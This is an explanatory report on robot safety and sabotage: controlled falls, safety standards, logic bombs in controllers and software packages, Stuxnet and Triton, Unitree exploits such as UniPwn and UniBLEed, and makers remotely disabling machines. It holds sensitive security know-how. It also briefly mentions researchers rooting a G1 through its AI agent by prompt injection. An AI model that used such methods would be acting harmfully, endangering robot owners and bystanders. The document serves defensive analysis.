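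The monitor can still make a robot safer by triggering a stop before the robot enters a state from which it would fall. Engineers can also use its warnings to find where the stopping controller needs work.

### Collapsing, kneeling and wheels

A robot that can't avoid falling can still control how it falls. The German company Neura Robotics makes an 80-kilogram biped called 4NE1. The company's founder told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee stops responding, the robot tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. A robot that drops on the spot endangers a smaller area than one that topples at full length, but it could still land on someone kneeling beside it.

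A controlled fall can protect a robot from damage. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a system that predicts an unavoidable fall and then switches to a protective movement. The system reduced peak contact forces by 68.3 percent and avoided 99.3 percent of collisions with the robot's vulnerable parts. These results don't show that people nearby are safer, because a movement that protects an expensive camera might swing an arm towards a bystander. The protective movement also needs power and working software, so it can't work after someone pulls out the battery.

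A robot needs much less balancing if it kneels or sits before anything goes wrong. Digit 5, which Agility Robotics introduced in September 2026, watches for people and moves aside, stops or sits down, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). If the seated posture is stable without torque, the robot can then switch off its motors and become fail-passive.

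Kneeling takes time, though, and the software has to keep the robot balanced on the way down, so a biped that loses power in mid-stride can't kneel. Digit 5 must also detect the person first, and Agility is still gathering evidence that it does so safely. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that the first customers will get the robot in the first half of 2027.

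Wheels avoid most of the problem. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, and its co-founder told the Wall Street Journal that they will not fall. A wheeled robot can still tip over if it brakes harder than

a = g × b / h

where b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the edge of the base. With b at 0.3 metres and the centre of mass 0.5 metres up, the limit is about 5.9 m/s². If the robot lifts a heavy box and its centre of mass rises to 1 metre, the limit halves. Designers can calculate these limits and keep well below them, which is much easier than proving that a balancing program never fails. But wheeled robots give up the stairs and rough ground that justify legs in the first place, and a robot that balances on two wheels falls without power just as a biped does.

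### Separate safety computers

Many humanoid makers add a second computer that can intervene when the main one makes a mistake. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains how Digit got one. The company first used only a remote emergency stop, then added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication with the robot failed, Digit fell. The G1 in the Siemens cell stayed upright after the same kind of fault because its own software made it stand still when communication was lost.

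Agility then moved a safety PLC into the robot and added a category 1 stop. The PLC meets performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Agility didn't think these changes protected people nearby well enough, and every Digit it has deployed works behind barriers.

A safety computer can detect a bug in the main controller and trigger a stop, but something still has to balance the robot while it stops. If the main controller has crashed, the safety computer has to balance the robot itself or let it fall. Balancing software is far more complex than the logic behind an emergency stop button, so it would be much harder to certify.

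A simpler option is for the safety computer to control only the fall. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes a controller for up to 30 joints that uses damping in the drives to turn an unavoidable fall into a guided one. Damping requires much less calculation than balancing, so it may be easier to certify. But Synapticon sells the controller, and the description contains no measurements of how hard the robot lands.

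### A standard for robots that balance

No published safety standard covers the industrial use of robots that must balance. Fraunhofer IPA found that existing rules on worst-case stopping distance and the safe condition after a power loss are hard to apply to humanoids. It reported in late 2025 that humanoids had no certified safety functions like those of collaborative arms.

The missing standard is ISO 25785-1. It will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means consultation on the draft has begun. TecnoAndroid reports that the committee was still reviewing it in September 2026 and that 89 member countries were to vote on it afterwards.

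Work on the standard officially began in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule, with more than 120 experts from 17 countries taking part. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* quotes Carole Franklin, who leads standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, as expecting publication around May 2028; Mint gives mid-2028. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which takes effect in January 2027, requires manufacturers to show that a power or network failure creates no hazard. For more than a year, they will have to do this without a dedicated standard to follow.

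ISO 25785-1 will also leave out many of the places where a falling humanoid would be most dangerous, because it will cover only workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It excludes homes, as well as robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely by remote. ISO plans to develop a second part separately, covering how companies install these robots for particular jobs.

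## What can a logic bomb do to a robot?

A logic bomb is malicious code that waits for a trigger, so it could halt a robot, spoil its work or wear it out months after the person who planted it has left. By contrast, the stops described so far act within seconds, and people nearby can usually see why the robot stopped. No public report appears to confirm a logic bomb in a working robot, so the evidence comes from laboratories and from attacks on other machines.

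### Placement, trigger and effect

Suppose a robot arm packs jars into boxes, and somebody has hidden code in its program that counts finished cycles. When the count reaches 500,000, the program stops sending movement commands and the arm stands still. If a cycle takes 12 seconds and the arm works 16 hours a day, this happens after 104 working days, or nearly five months.

Every logic bomb has a placement, a trigger and an effect. Placement is how the code gets into the system, here through an edit to the arm's program. The trigger is the 500,000th cycle, and the effect is the halt. A saboteur could keep the same trigger but choose a different effect, such as making the arm set each jar down slightly off centre.

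The halt would do little harm. The arm's emergency stop would still work, and a technician could reload a clean copy of the program if the factory had kept one.

A maker might install the same counter openly, so that the arm won't run again until the owner greases the gears. The counter would then be a maintenance function, or a kill switch that the owner knows about. It is a logic bomb only if someone hides it from the owner in order to do harm.

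A logic bomb need not copy itself into other programs or computers as a virus does, although some malware combines the two. A remote takeover needs a connection to the robot, but a logic bomb already in the controller does not, so pulling out the network cable would not disarm it.

### An insider's bomb

People who already work on a system can most easily plant a logic bomb in it. The US Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes the case of Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Ohio who was sentenced to four years in prison in August 2025. A reorganisation in 2018 had reduced his responsibilities and system access. By August 2019 he had planted code that crashed the company's servers and a program that would lock out all users if the company disabled his account. On 9 September the company put him on leave and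 asked for his laptop, and the program locked out thousands of users around the world. Lu's sabotage cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The prosecutors call this program a kill switch, but the company didn't know about it, so it was a logic bomb. It affected a company network and no robots. The trigger suited Lu's purpose because the company set it off by removing him. The program's name, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", also identified him.

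Between 2014 and 2016, David Tinley, a contractor at a Siemens branch in Pennsylvania, planted code that made the branch's software malfunction after a certain date, so that the company would hire him again to repair it. Siemens did not know the cause of the faults at first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Siemens Contractor Jailed for Planting Logic Bombs*.

### Ladder logic bombs

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) control many factory machines, including the conveyors and fixtures around robots. These industrial computers read sensors and switch motors, valves and pumps. Engineers often program them in ladder logic, a graphical language that looks like a wiring diagram, in which each horizontal rung represents one rule. *On Ladder Logic Bombs in Industrial Control Systems* (Govil, Agrawal and Tippenhauer, 2017) examines malicious code written in ladder logic and related languages.

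The researchers first tried to replace the firmware, or built-in operating software, of a Rockwell Automation controller. The controller rejected their version because its digital certificate did not come from the maker, but it accepted new control programs without checking who had sent them. Some controllers have a physical switch that blocks remote changes, though the researchers observed that plants often leave it set to allow changes because this is more convenient.

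The team built four prototypes and tried them on a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore, not on a robot:

- One put the controller into an endless loop when a particular input arrived. In the program it looked like an ordinary addition block.
- One waited for a sequence of inputs and then added a fixed amount to the sensor readings.
- One recorded sensitive data on the controller's memory card, for someone to collect later.
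- One caused a fault that halted the processor and that a hard reset did not clear.

Each logic bomb increased the program's memory use by only about 3 to 4 percent. In a robot cell, false readings would probably be the most worrying effect, because the machines would keep moving based on wrong information.

The researchers also asked six teams from universities and industry to find three bombs. They excluded one team that got an answer by an unrelated route. Of the other five, one found all three bombs, one found only one and three found none. Some participants had little experience of ladder logic, and five teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate. But the teams knew there was something to find, and a maintenance engineer normally doesn't.

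Govil and colleagues proposed two defences for controllers already in use. A monitoring system could watch the network for program changes and raise an alarm. It would miss changes made through a cable plugged into the controller, and an attacker could fake an authorised engineer's network address. The more promising proposal is a central store of approved programs. A tool regularly compares the program in each controller with the approved copy and shows an engineer any differences.

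Comparing two programs is much easier than inspecting one, because nobody has to understand the code to see that it has changed. The method fails if an authorised engineer puts the bomb into the approved copy, or if the attacker controls the engineer's computer. Govil and colleagues left both cases out of their study, although insiders like Lu have the necessary access.

In 2022 the security company Claroty showed that many Rockwell controllers stored the readable program separately from the compiled version they ran. An attacker could change only the compiled version, and an engineer who checked only the readable program would see nothing wrong. According to a 2021 survey of attacks on industrial systems, *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures*, most coding standards for ladder logic were specific to a company or sector and aimed at running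 the process well rather than keeping it secure.

### Sabotage in a software package

Sometimes the victim installs the malicious code. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages in NuGet, a public library of ready-made components for programs on Microsoft's .NET platform. The packages worked as advertised, but each also contained about 20 lines of sabotage among thousands of lines of useful code. They were downloaded 9,488 times in total, though this figure doesn't measure the number of victims.

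Several of the packages work with databases and remain dormant until August 2027 or November 2028. After that, each database query has a 20 percent chance of crashing the program. The package aimed at industry, Sharp7Extend, imitates a popular library that lets ordinary computers communicate with Siemens PLCs. It can crash the program from installation until June 2028. Once the program has run for 30 to 90 minutes, about 80 percent of its commands to change values in the PLC also fail without an error message.

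The crashes can prevent the silent failures from ever starting. Pandya assumes ten operations a minute in a factory, which would produce a crash after about 30 seconds on average. At that rate, the program will almost certainly crash before the half hour it takes for the silent failures to begin, and every restart resets the delay. The silent failures therefore matter mainly in software that rarely calls the crashing function, perhaps only once when it connects.

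Pandya warns that safety systems might not engage. That could happen in a plant that sends safety commands through an ordinary PC program, but a properly built emergency stop does not depend on such a program. NuGet has since removed the packages, according to Particle.news' *Malicious NuGet Packages With Delayed Sabotage Removed After Socket Discovery*. Removing them does not delete copies that companies have already built into their software.

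### Attacks on a real robot arm

Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues tested attacks on an ABB IRB 140 robot arm. Their 2017 paper, *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, is the academic counterpart of *Rogue Robots* and explains how far each attack went.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker changes | How far the team took it |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop | Settings that keep the joints on their path | Carried out on the arm |
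| Displayed state | What the handheld unit shows the operator | Carried out; the screen showed the motors as off when they were on |
| Actual state | The operating mode, for example from manual to automatic | Not tested; the software of another ABB robot suggested that it would work |
| Production program | The task itself | Possible with the access gained, but no separate demonstration |
| Calibration | Stored corrections for the joint sensors | Altered files loaded, but the robot not started |

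The team carried out these attacks without a hidden condition to trigger them, so they were not logic bombs. Adding such a condition would make any of them a logic bomb.

The team did not start the robot with the altered calibration because that might have wrecked part of a set-up worth about $75,000. Instead, a technician who normally operated the arm examined the files and confirmed that they would be destructive. His judgement and the team's analysis of the controller's software are reasonable evidence that code could break this arm, but weaker evidence than a physical test that broke it.

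The team carried out the attack on accuracy in full. A control loop measures how far a joint is from its intended position and corrects the error. The team halved the setting that determines how strongly the loop corrects errors in the first joint, then commanded the arm to move in a straight line. The arm's path differed from the normal one by less than 2 millimetres, which can be enough to ruin a workpiece in some kinds of machining.

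A slight error like this can do more harm than a halt because production continues. Quarta and colleagues quote a manager at the robot maker FANUC who put the cost of unplanned downtime at up to $20,000 a minute and $2 million for a single incident. Suppose an arm welds 60 car bodies an hour and weakens one weld in each. After five 16-hour days, 4,800 bodies have the defect. Inspecting and repairing them at an illustrative $500 each would cost $2.4 million, and a defective car that reaches a customer could injure someone. But a factory that tests every weld might find the problem within an hour, in which case a halt would be more expensive.

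### What has changed since 2017

ABB patched or mitigated all the flaws the team reported and published a security notice before the paper came out. These fixes protect only the robots whose owners install the updates. Many factories delay updates because they interrupt production and may introduce new faults. The robot standard ISO 10218 and the EU's Machinery Regulation now cover cybersecurity.

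*Rogue Automation*, a 2020 report by Maggi and Pogliani, examined the programming environments of eight leading robot makers and found that a more basic weakness remained. A controller might check who was allowed to load a program, but once the program was running it could do almost anything. A phone app, by contrast, needs permission to use the microphone. The researchers wrote disarmed malware in one of the robot languages to show that it could spread from one vulnerable robot to another. They also described how a factory might receive malicious code from a system integrator, the contractor that programs its robots, and install it without any special check.

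In another experiment, they deliberately misconfigured a robot's safety system and then sent the robot false coordinates. The arm hit an object hard enough to knock off its own tool. When the safety system was set up correctly, it stopped the motors every time. Malicious code in a task program can therefore interrupt production fairly easily, but to cause a collision it also has to get past the safety system.

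### Stuxnet and slow damage

Stuxnet, the best-known case of code that damages machinery, attacked uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. These are fast-spinning cylinders, not robots, but their controllers did the same kind of work as those in a factory. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, found two attack routines in Stuxnet. The earlier, more complex one raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and the later one changed the speed of the rotors.

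The pressure attack used the plant's protection system. Iran's centrifuges broke often, so valves isolated a failing one while the rest kept running. If too many valves closed in one group, the pressure rose, and another valve released the excess. Stuxnet infected the Siemens controllers that ran this system. Each controller could manage up to 984 centrifuges. The malicious code sat between the legitimate program and the electrical signals. It let that program work normally until the attack began, then cut it off from the real inputs and outputs.

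The attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once. Langner argues that they avoided this because Iranian engineers would soon have found the cause. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* reports that they more likely wanted to strain the rotors so that the rotors would break early, though not necessarily during an attack. It is unclear how well this worked, because nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and the centrifuges were unreliable anyway.

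Quarta and colleagues describe a similar possibility for robots. Code that repeatedly started and stopped a motor would wear out the motor and its brakes. The owner might replace the worn parts and blame their quality.

### Triton and the safety controller

In 2017 attackers installed malware called Triton, or Trisis, on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were meant to shut the plant down if the process became dangerous. Triton let the attackers read and change the controllers' memory. It apparently caused a fault accidentally. The controllers shut down part of the plant, and investigators found the malware.

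Triton was more a remote access tool than a logic bomb, and it did not involve robots, but the safety PLC in a robot cell could have the same weakness. Its redundant processors would be little help if both ran the same altered program. An attacker who avoided the mistake made in the 2017 Triton attack could leave the cell with an emergency stop button that does nothing. Regular tests of the button would probably reveal this, but workers would still be relying on it until the next test.

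### The missing case

Of these examples, only the experiments by Quarta and colleagues and by Maggi and Pogliani involved robots, and both took place in laboratories. The lack of a confirmed case in a deployed robot is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a well-made logic bomb looks like an ordinary fault and companies have little reason to publicize an embarrassing attack. But criminals may have little use for such code, because they can usually extort money from a factory by encrypting its office computers.

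### Why a logic bomb makes a poor stop

A person needs prior access to the robot's software to plant a logic bomb, and anyone with that access could usually stop the robot directly. A logic bomb doesn't help someone without access when a robot is moving towards them.

The code also has to fit the target. Stuxnet acted only on controllers with a matching configuration, and its creators knew the plant's valves and pressures in detail. Maggi and Pogliani estimate that a laboratory for preparing an attack on an industrial robot would cost between $20,000 and $250,000. A simulator reduces that cost, and ABB's simulator shares most of its code with the real controller, but a simulator cannot show how a particular factory uses its arm.

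The bomb then has to stay in the robot's software until it triggers. The jar-packing arm gets a new program when the factory changes the size of its boxes, and the counter is lost unless someone copies it into that program. An update or a replacement controller could also remove it.

Even if the bomb survives, whoever planted it cannot test the trigger on the real robot without revealing the bomb. If the factory drops from two shifts to one, the counter will take nearly ten months to trigger the bomb instead of five. The halt may also come at a bad moment, when an arm could be holding a heavy part over a conveyor. A walking robot might fall if the code stopped its balancing software. The person who planted the bomb may be hundreds of kilometres away, not knowing who is standing next to the robot and unable to cancel the halt.

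### What it does better than physical means

Some of these drawbacks help a saboteur. Because of the delay, the saboteur doesn't have to be there when the robot stops, as someone who cuts a cable does. A contractor who hid a counter in the code in March might be working for another company in August. Lu lost this protection by tying the trigger to his own name.

Malicious code can also stay hidden for a very long time, and is much harder to find than a cut cable or a jammed gear. In 2026 researchers described Fast16, sabotage software with components that may date from 2005. It altered the results of engineering calculations, and Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes it as almost certainly the work of a state. The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* reports that it acted only when the density of a simulated material passed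 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only under the shock compression of a nuclear device. An engineer who tested the infected program on an ordinary problem would therefore have got the right answer.

A logic bomb's biggest advantage over physical sabotage is that it can reach many robots at once. Disabling 300 robot arms with a tool means going to each one. A system integrator's standard program could carry the same code to all 300 through normal deliveries, and a date trigger could halt them in the same minute, even in different countries. A maker's update channel, or flaws like those researchers have found in Unitree's robots, could spread the code to machines outside factories. But the code would have to work on every version of the robot, and each extra copy would give somebody another chance to find the code.

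## Can a robot be taken over or disabled remotely?

A logic bomb runs on its own once it is in place, but someone with a live connection to a robot can decide what it does from minute to minute. An outsider can get such a connection by exploiting a weakness in the robot or in the servers it relies on, as security researchers have demonstrated on several commercial robots. The robot's maker or owner can connect through a channel that the maker built in, such as an app, an account or an update service. Makers have used such channels to disable machines they had already sold.

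### UniPwn

Many makers let owners connect a new robot to Wi-Fi from a phone over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack in which a stranger within Bluetooth range could use this setup function to take over four Unitree models, the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* called it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

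The attack combined two common weaknesses. Unitree had built the same secret key into all these robots. NVD's *CVE-2025-60250* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classes this as a hard-coded cryptographic key. If the key leaks from one robot, it no longer protects any of them. The setup software could also run text it received as a command, a flaw called command injection. The attack gave root access, the highest level of privilege on a Linux computer, which allows its holder to read or change anything on it.

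Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only reboots the robot, but even that would probably make a standing G1 fall. Makris warned that an attacker could also hide a program in the robot's startup routine and block new firmware, so the owner could no longer repair the robot with an update.

The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, it said it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists the humanoids as vulnerable up to firmware version 1.4.4 and the quadrupeds up to 1.1.8.

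### UniBLEed

On 27 August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published two more ways to gain root access in a write-up called UniBLEed. These work on the G1 EDU, a version of the G1 sold separately from the basic model. The computer he took over runs the robot's motors, camera and speaker, so root access to it gives control of the whole robot, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots.

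One attack starts over Bluetooth and the other from the robot's local network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classes the Bluetooth flaw as missing authentication: the robot accepts an important request without checking who sent it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) classes the network flaw as path traversal, where an attacker can make a program write a file outside its proper folder. The severity scores in the table run from 0 to 10 and use version 3 of the usual scoring system.

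| | UniPwn | UniBLEed, Bluetooth | UniBLEed, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | September 2025 | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Models | G1, H1, Go2, B2 | G1 EDU | G1 EDU |
| Latest firmware listed as vulnerable | 1.4.4 (humanoids), 1.1.8 (quadrupeds) | 1.5.2 | 1.5.2 |
| Attacker's position | In Bluetooth range | In Bluetooth range | On the local network |
| Access gained | Root | Root | Root |
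| Severity | 7.3 | 7.5 | 8.8 |

According to Laflamme, the earliest affected version is 1.4.5, just after the last version on the UniPwn list. If these version numbers are right, an owner who updated a G1 EDU just far enough to escape UniPwn was exposed to the second attack.

The Bluetooth attack also depended on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, the servers that its robots and apps use over the internet. The service gave a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. Unitree added this check in July 2026, before the flaw became public. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that an attacker now needs either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Keys collected before the fix might still work, unless Unitree has since changed them.

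On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that Unitree had fixed the firmware. The British news site Modern Robotics & A.I. reports in *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. This version reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked this himself. It is also unconfirmed whether other Unitree models have the same flaws.

Unitree handled the second disclosure much better than the first. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that the company repaired the cloud service within about two months, paid Laflamme $5,000 and worked with him in a way he found close to ideal. (Modern Robotics & A.I. puts his rewards at $6,700.)

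### How far could an infection spread?

Makris and Finisterre call UniPwn wormable, meaning an infected robot could find others in Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists the flaw as not automatable and records only proof-of-concept code. Laflamme tested the idea, but only on two G1s in one room, and the exact method he used no longer works since the repair to the cloud service.

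A worm that travels by Bluetooth can spread only where robots are close together. If robots are scattered at random with density d, the average number within range r of any one of them is

n = d × π × r²

Suppose Bluetooth reaches 30 metres. In a warehouse 100 metres square with 50 robots, each would have about 14 others in range (somewhat fewer near the walls), and an infection could soon spread from one robot to all 50. If a thousand delivery robots were spread over a city of 100 square kilometres, each would have an average of 0.03 others in range, and most infected robots would have no others to infect. But delivery robots move around, and a shared charging station would bring them within range of each other every day.

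### Attacks over the internet

An attacker doesn't have to be within radio range if the weakness is in the maker's servers. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk for a conference of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that let them take over any G1 robot connected to the internet. They also gained root access through the robot's AI agent by prompt injection, feeding a language model text that it wrongly follows as an instruction.

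Household robots have had a similar problem. Each of Shark's connected vacuums carried a digital certificate that identified it to the company's cloud service. A researcher known as tokay0 found that the certificate from one vacuum could also authorise commands to others in the same region, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. He demonstrated this on two vacuums he had bought, and on models with a camera he could watch the live picture. Over 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of them replied in a way associated with the command function. The 674,000 figure is an estimate of how many machines an attacker might have reached. There is no public evidence that anyone attacked them.

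SharkNinja, the maker, had fixed the problem on its servers by 20 July 2026, so owners did not need to install anything. A firmware fix takes much longer to reach every robot because owners have to install it.

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Anyone connected to its Wi-Fi could open the control page without a password, steer the robot and disable it by triggering the emergency stop, which was meant to protect people. A related flaw let an intruder cut off the real operator and prevent them from taking back control. INCIBE's advisory on these flaws reported no fix.

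A database that the Robotic Hacking Community launched in December 2026 suggests that these cases are typical. Of its 255 records on robots, 167 describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. Only 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix. But researchers look for network flaws because those are the most serious, and cheap, popular robots get the most attention, so the numbers are a poor measure of how secure the average robot is. Because the database counts flaws, it also doesn't show how often robots are attacked.

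### Has anyone attacked a humanoid?

In 2025 Surve and colleagues wrote that no major, publicly documented cyberattack had targeted a humanoid. From 89 papers, they collected 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences. They also scored three robots, Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit, on how well their defences covered the risks, and the scores ranged from 39.9 to 79.5 percent. They found the fewest defences for attacks on the interface between people and robots, such as voice commands too high-pitched for people to hear.

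Their statement still seems to hold at the end of 2026. UniPwn and UniBLEed are serious, but both are demonstrations by researchers. The headline of a blog post by the security company Rescana mentions "active exploitation" of UniBLEed, but the text reports no use by criminals or state groups and attributes every known case to independent researchers. As with logic bombs, the lack of a public case is only weak evidence, and until recently there were few humanoids to attack.

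In May 2024, strangers took over several Ecovacs robot vacuums in American homes and shouted abuse through their speakers. The attackers could also drive the vacuums around, but a vacuum is small enough to pick up. A hijacked humanoid is much harder to deal with, so a bystander would want a switch that works whatever the attacker does.

### Would root access defeat the physical switch?

Laflamme, quoted by Paganini, warns that someone with root access to a G1 could turn off collision detection and other safety checks. Neither the press reports nor the official records of UniPwn and UniBLEed describe a test of the robot's power switch during an attack, so whether the switch would still work on these robots is an open question. The answer depends on what the switch does.

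No program can reconnect a circuit that a mechanical switch has opened. But if pressing a button only sends a signal to the main computer, an attacker who controls that computer can ignore the signal. Many battery packs are between these two cases, because each pack has its own small processor that switches the output electronically. An attacker with root access to the main computer could override such a switch only if that computer could also send commands to the battery's processor. A stop command from a handheld radio unit is probably the least reliable of these, since the robot's software has to carry it out.

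The stop in the Siemens test cell has the same weakness, because its last step is a message to the G1's own walking software. An attacker with root access to the computer that runs this software could presumably make the robot ignore the message, and the certified equipment would have no other way to stop it. A factory arm with contactors in its motor supply does not have this weakness, unless the attacker has also altered the safety PLC.

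Removing a G1's battery would stop the robot whatever an attacker had done to its software. But someone would have to get close to the robot while the attacker controlled it, and it would fall when it lost power.

### What the G1 sends to its maker

A robot's maker may have a constant connection to it, whereas an attacker has to break in. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, examined this connection on a G1. He took the robot apart, studied the files on its computer, tried to break its encryption and recorded the messages it sent. He founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

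Two programs on the robot connected to servers in China within seconds of startup. One was set to report the robot's condition every 300 seconds. The messages Mayoral-Vilches captured contained battery voltages and temperatures, the robot's tilt, the position of each joint, and a list of running programs. The other program handled updates and could receive commands. If the connection failed, the robot reconnected automatically. Mayoral-Vilches found no request for the owner's consent and no way to opt out.

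He goes further and calls the robot a surveillance platform that sends out sound and images. The evidence for this is much weaker. The G1 does have microphones and a camera, as well as software that could stream video, but the captured messages that he describes contain neither sound nor pictures. His traffic figures also disagree with each other. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server, which works out at

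187,378 × 8 / 600 ≈ 2,500 bits per second

The audit gives 1.03 million bits per second for the same connection, about 400 times the lower rate. At the audit's rate, the robot would have sent 77 megabytes. The lower rate is far too low for live video, but a short recording could miss a stream that somebody switches on only occasionally.

He gave the robot's security a B+ and thought it was probably the most elaborate of any commercial robot so far, even though he recovered a key that was identical on every G1. Much of that security prevents owners from changing the settings or switching off the reports.

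Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to put Unitree robots on an isolated network and turn off Bluetooth. This keeps out many attackers, but a robot that can't connect to its manufacturer can't download security fixes.

### Updates, accounts and permission to run

Many household robots depend on their maker's servers even for simple jobs. When the owner of a robot vacuum taps "clean" in an app, the command often goes through a server, possibly in another country, even if the vacuum is in the next room. If the server is down, the app stops working, but a button on the vacuum usually still works.

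Over-the-air updates give the maker more control, because they can change anything the robot's software does. The maker signs new firmware with a private digital key, and the robot downloads it and checks the signature before installing it. This check is meant to ensure that only the maker can change the robot, but it fails if someone else can produce a package that passes. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* describes such a weakness in all of Unitree's products as of February 2026. An outsider could alter an update and the robot would still accept it as genuine. There was no publicly known way to install the altered update without the owner noticing.

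Even if an update channel is well protected against outsiders, the maker could use a single update to lower the top speed of every robot it has sold, remove a function or stop the robots altogether.

An account lock links a robot to one user, which makes a stolen robot less valuable. It can also make a second-hand robot useless if the previous owner never unlinked it from their account. The maker can lock a robot with a direct command, or design it to run only while a server keeps renewing its permission. Disconnecting a robot protects it from a direct command, but a robot that needs renewed permission will eventually stop if disconnected, much as it would if a watchdog timer expired.

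### Machines that makers have disabled

The mildest way to disable a robot remotely is to shut down the online service it uses. Vorwerk, the German owner of the vacuum brand Neato, shut down Neato's servers in 2025. The vacuums still cleaned when someone pressed the button, but their app and schedules stopped working. Moxie, a companion robot for children that cost about $800, depended far more on its servers. Its maker, Embodied, ran out of money in late 2024 and warned parents that the robot would soon stop working. The company later released software that let technically skilled owners run a replacement server at home.

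Harishankar Narayanan, an engineer in India, believes that the maker of his iLife A11 robot vacuum disabled it remotely. It stopped working a few days after he blocked it from sending data to the company. It worked at the service centre, then failed again after he took it home. When he opened it up, he found a record of a remote command that matched the time of the failure, and reversing the change made the vacuum work again. This is one owner's account, and it doesn't establish whether a person or an automatic system sent the command. Still, a software change had been enough to stop a vacuum whose motors and battery were fine.

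The clearest case of remote disabling dates from 2022, when Russian troops took tractors and combine harvesters worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of the machines ended up in Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away by road, where the thieves found that someone had locked them remotely. The thieves could still strip the machines for parts, and might eventually have found someone to bypass the lock.

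In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo, tested a Chinese Yutong bus inside a mine, away from outside radio signals. It found that the maker could reach the bus's battery and power control system through the connection used for software updates, and could in theory disable the bus. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had done this. Like the tractor case, the test suggests that a maker could remotely disable robots in another country.

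### The American listing of foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced advanced robots to its list of equipment considered an unacceptable risk to national security. Devices with a radio generally need the FCC's approval before anyone can sell them in the United States, and new equipment on the list can't get it. The decision applies only to new models and excludes fixed industrial robots.

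Two risks could justify such a decision: robots might send sensitive information abroad, or a foreign maker might disable or misuse them. The G1 audit partly supports the first, because the robot reports its condition to servers in China without the user's permission. There is good evidence that makers can disable machines remotely, but no public case appears to show a Chinese company doing this to robots abroad on its government's orders.

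Beijing calls the listing protectionist, and it has a point, because American humanoid makers will face less competition at home from China, which builds the most humanoids. The rule is also based on where a robot comes from and includes no security test. The Vision 60, which Ghost Robotics builds in Philadelphia, has an open control page for which INCIBE reported no fix. G1s already in American laboratories can stay there, even if they still run vulnerable firmware.

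But a security test alone would not address the American concern, because a robot with no known flaws would still accept updates from its maker, and the maker has to obey the laws of its own country. Requiring robots to work without the maker's servers and to install updates only with the owner's approval would reduce this risk for robots from any country, but it would also slow security fixes.

Excluding fixed arms is easier to defend on grounds of privacy than of remote control. A welding arm's sensors pick up little beyond its cell, and its fence and emergency stop protect the people nearby. But if a foreign maker used an update to shut machines down, halting a country's car factories would do more damage than stopping its humanoids.

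## How have robots been stopped in practice?

Security researchers have shown several ways to stop a robot from a distance, but most documented cases outside laboratories are more ordinary. People have held robots back by hand, knocked them over and shot at them. Whole fleets have halted because of a fault or a power cut.

### The dancing robot in Cupertino

In early 2026 a humanoid robot was dancing for customers at a branch of the hot-pot chain Haidilao in Cupertino, California, when it came too close to a table. It slapped the table and sent chopsticks and sauce flying, according to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*. A video of the incident spread in March, a few weeks after it happened, according to Ngo (2026), *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*.

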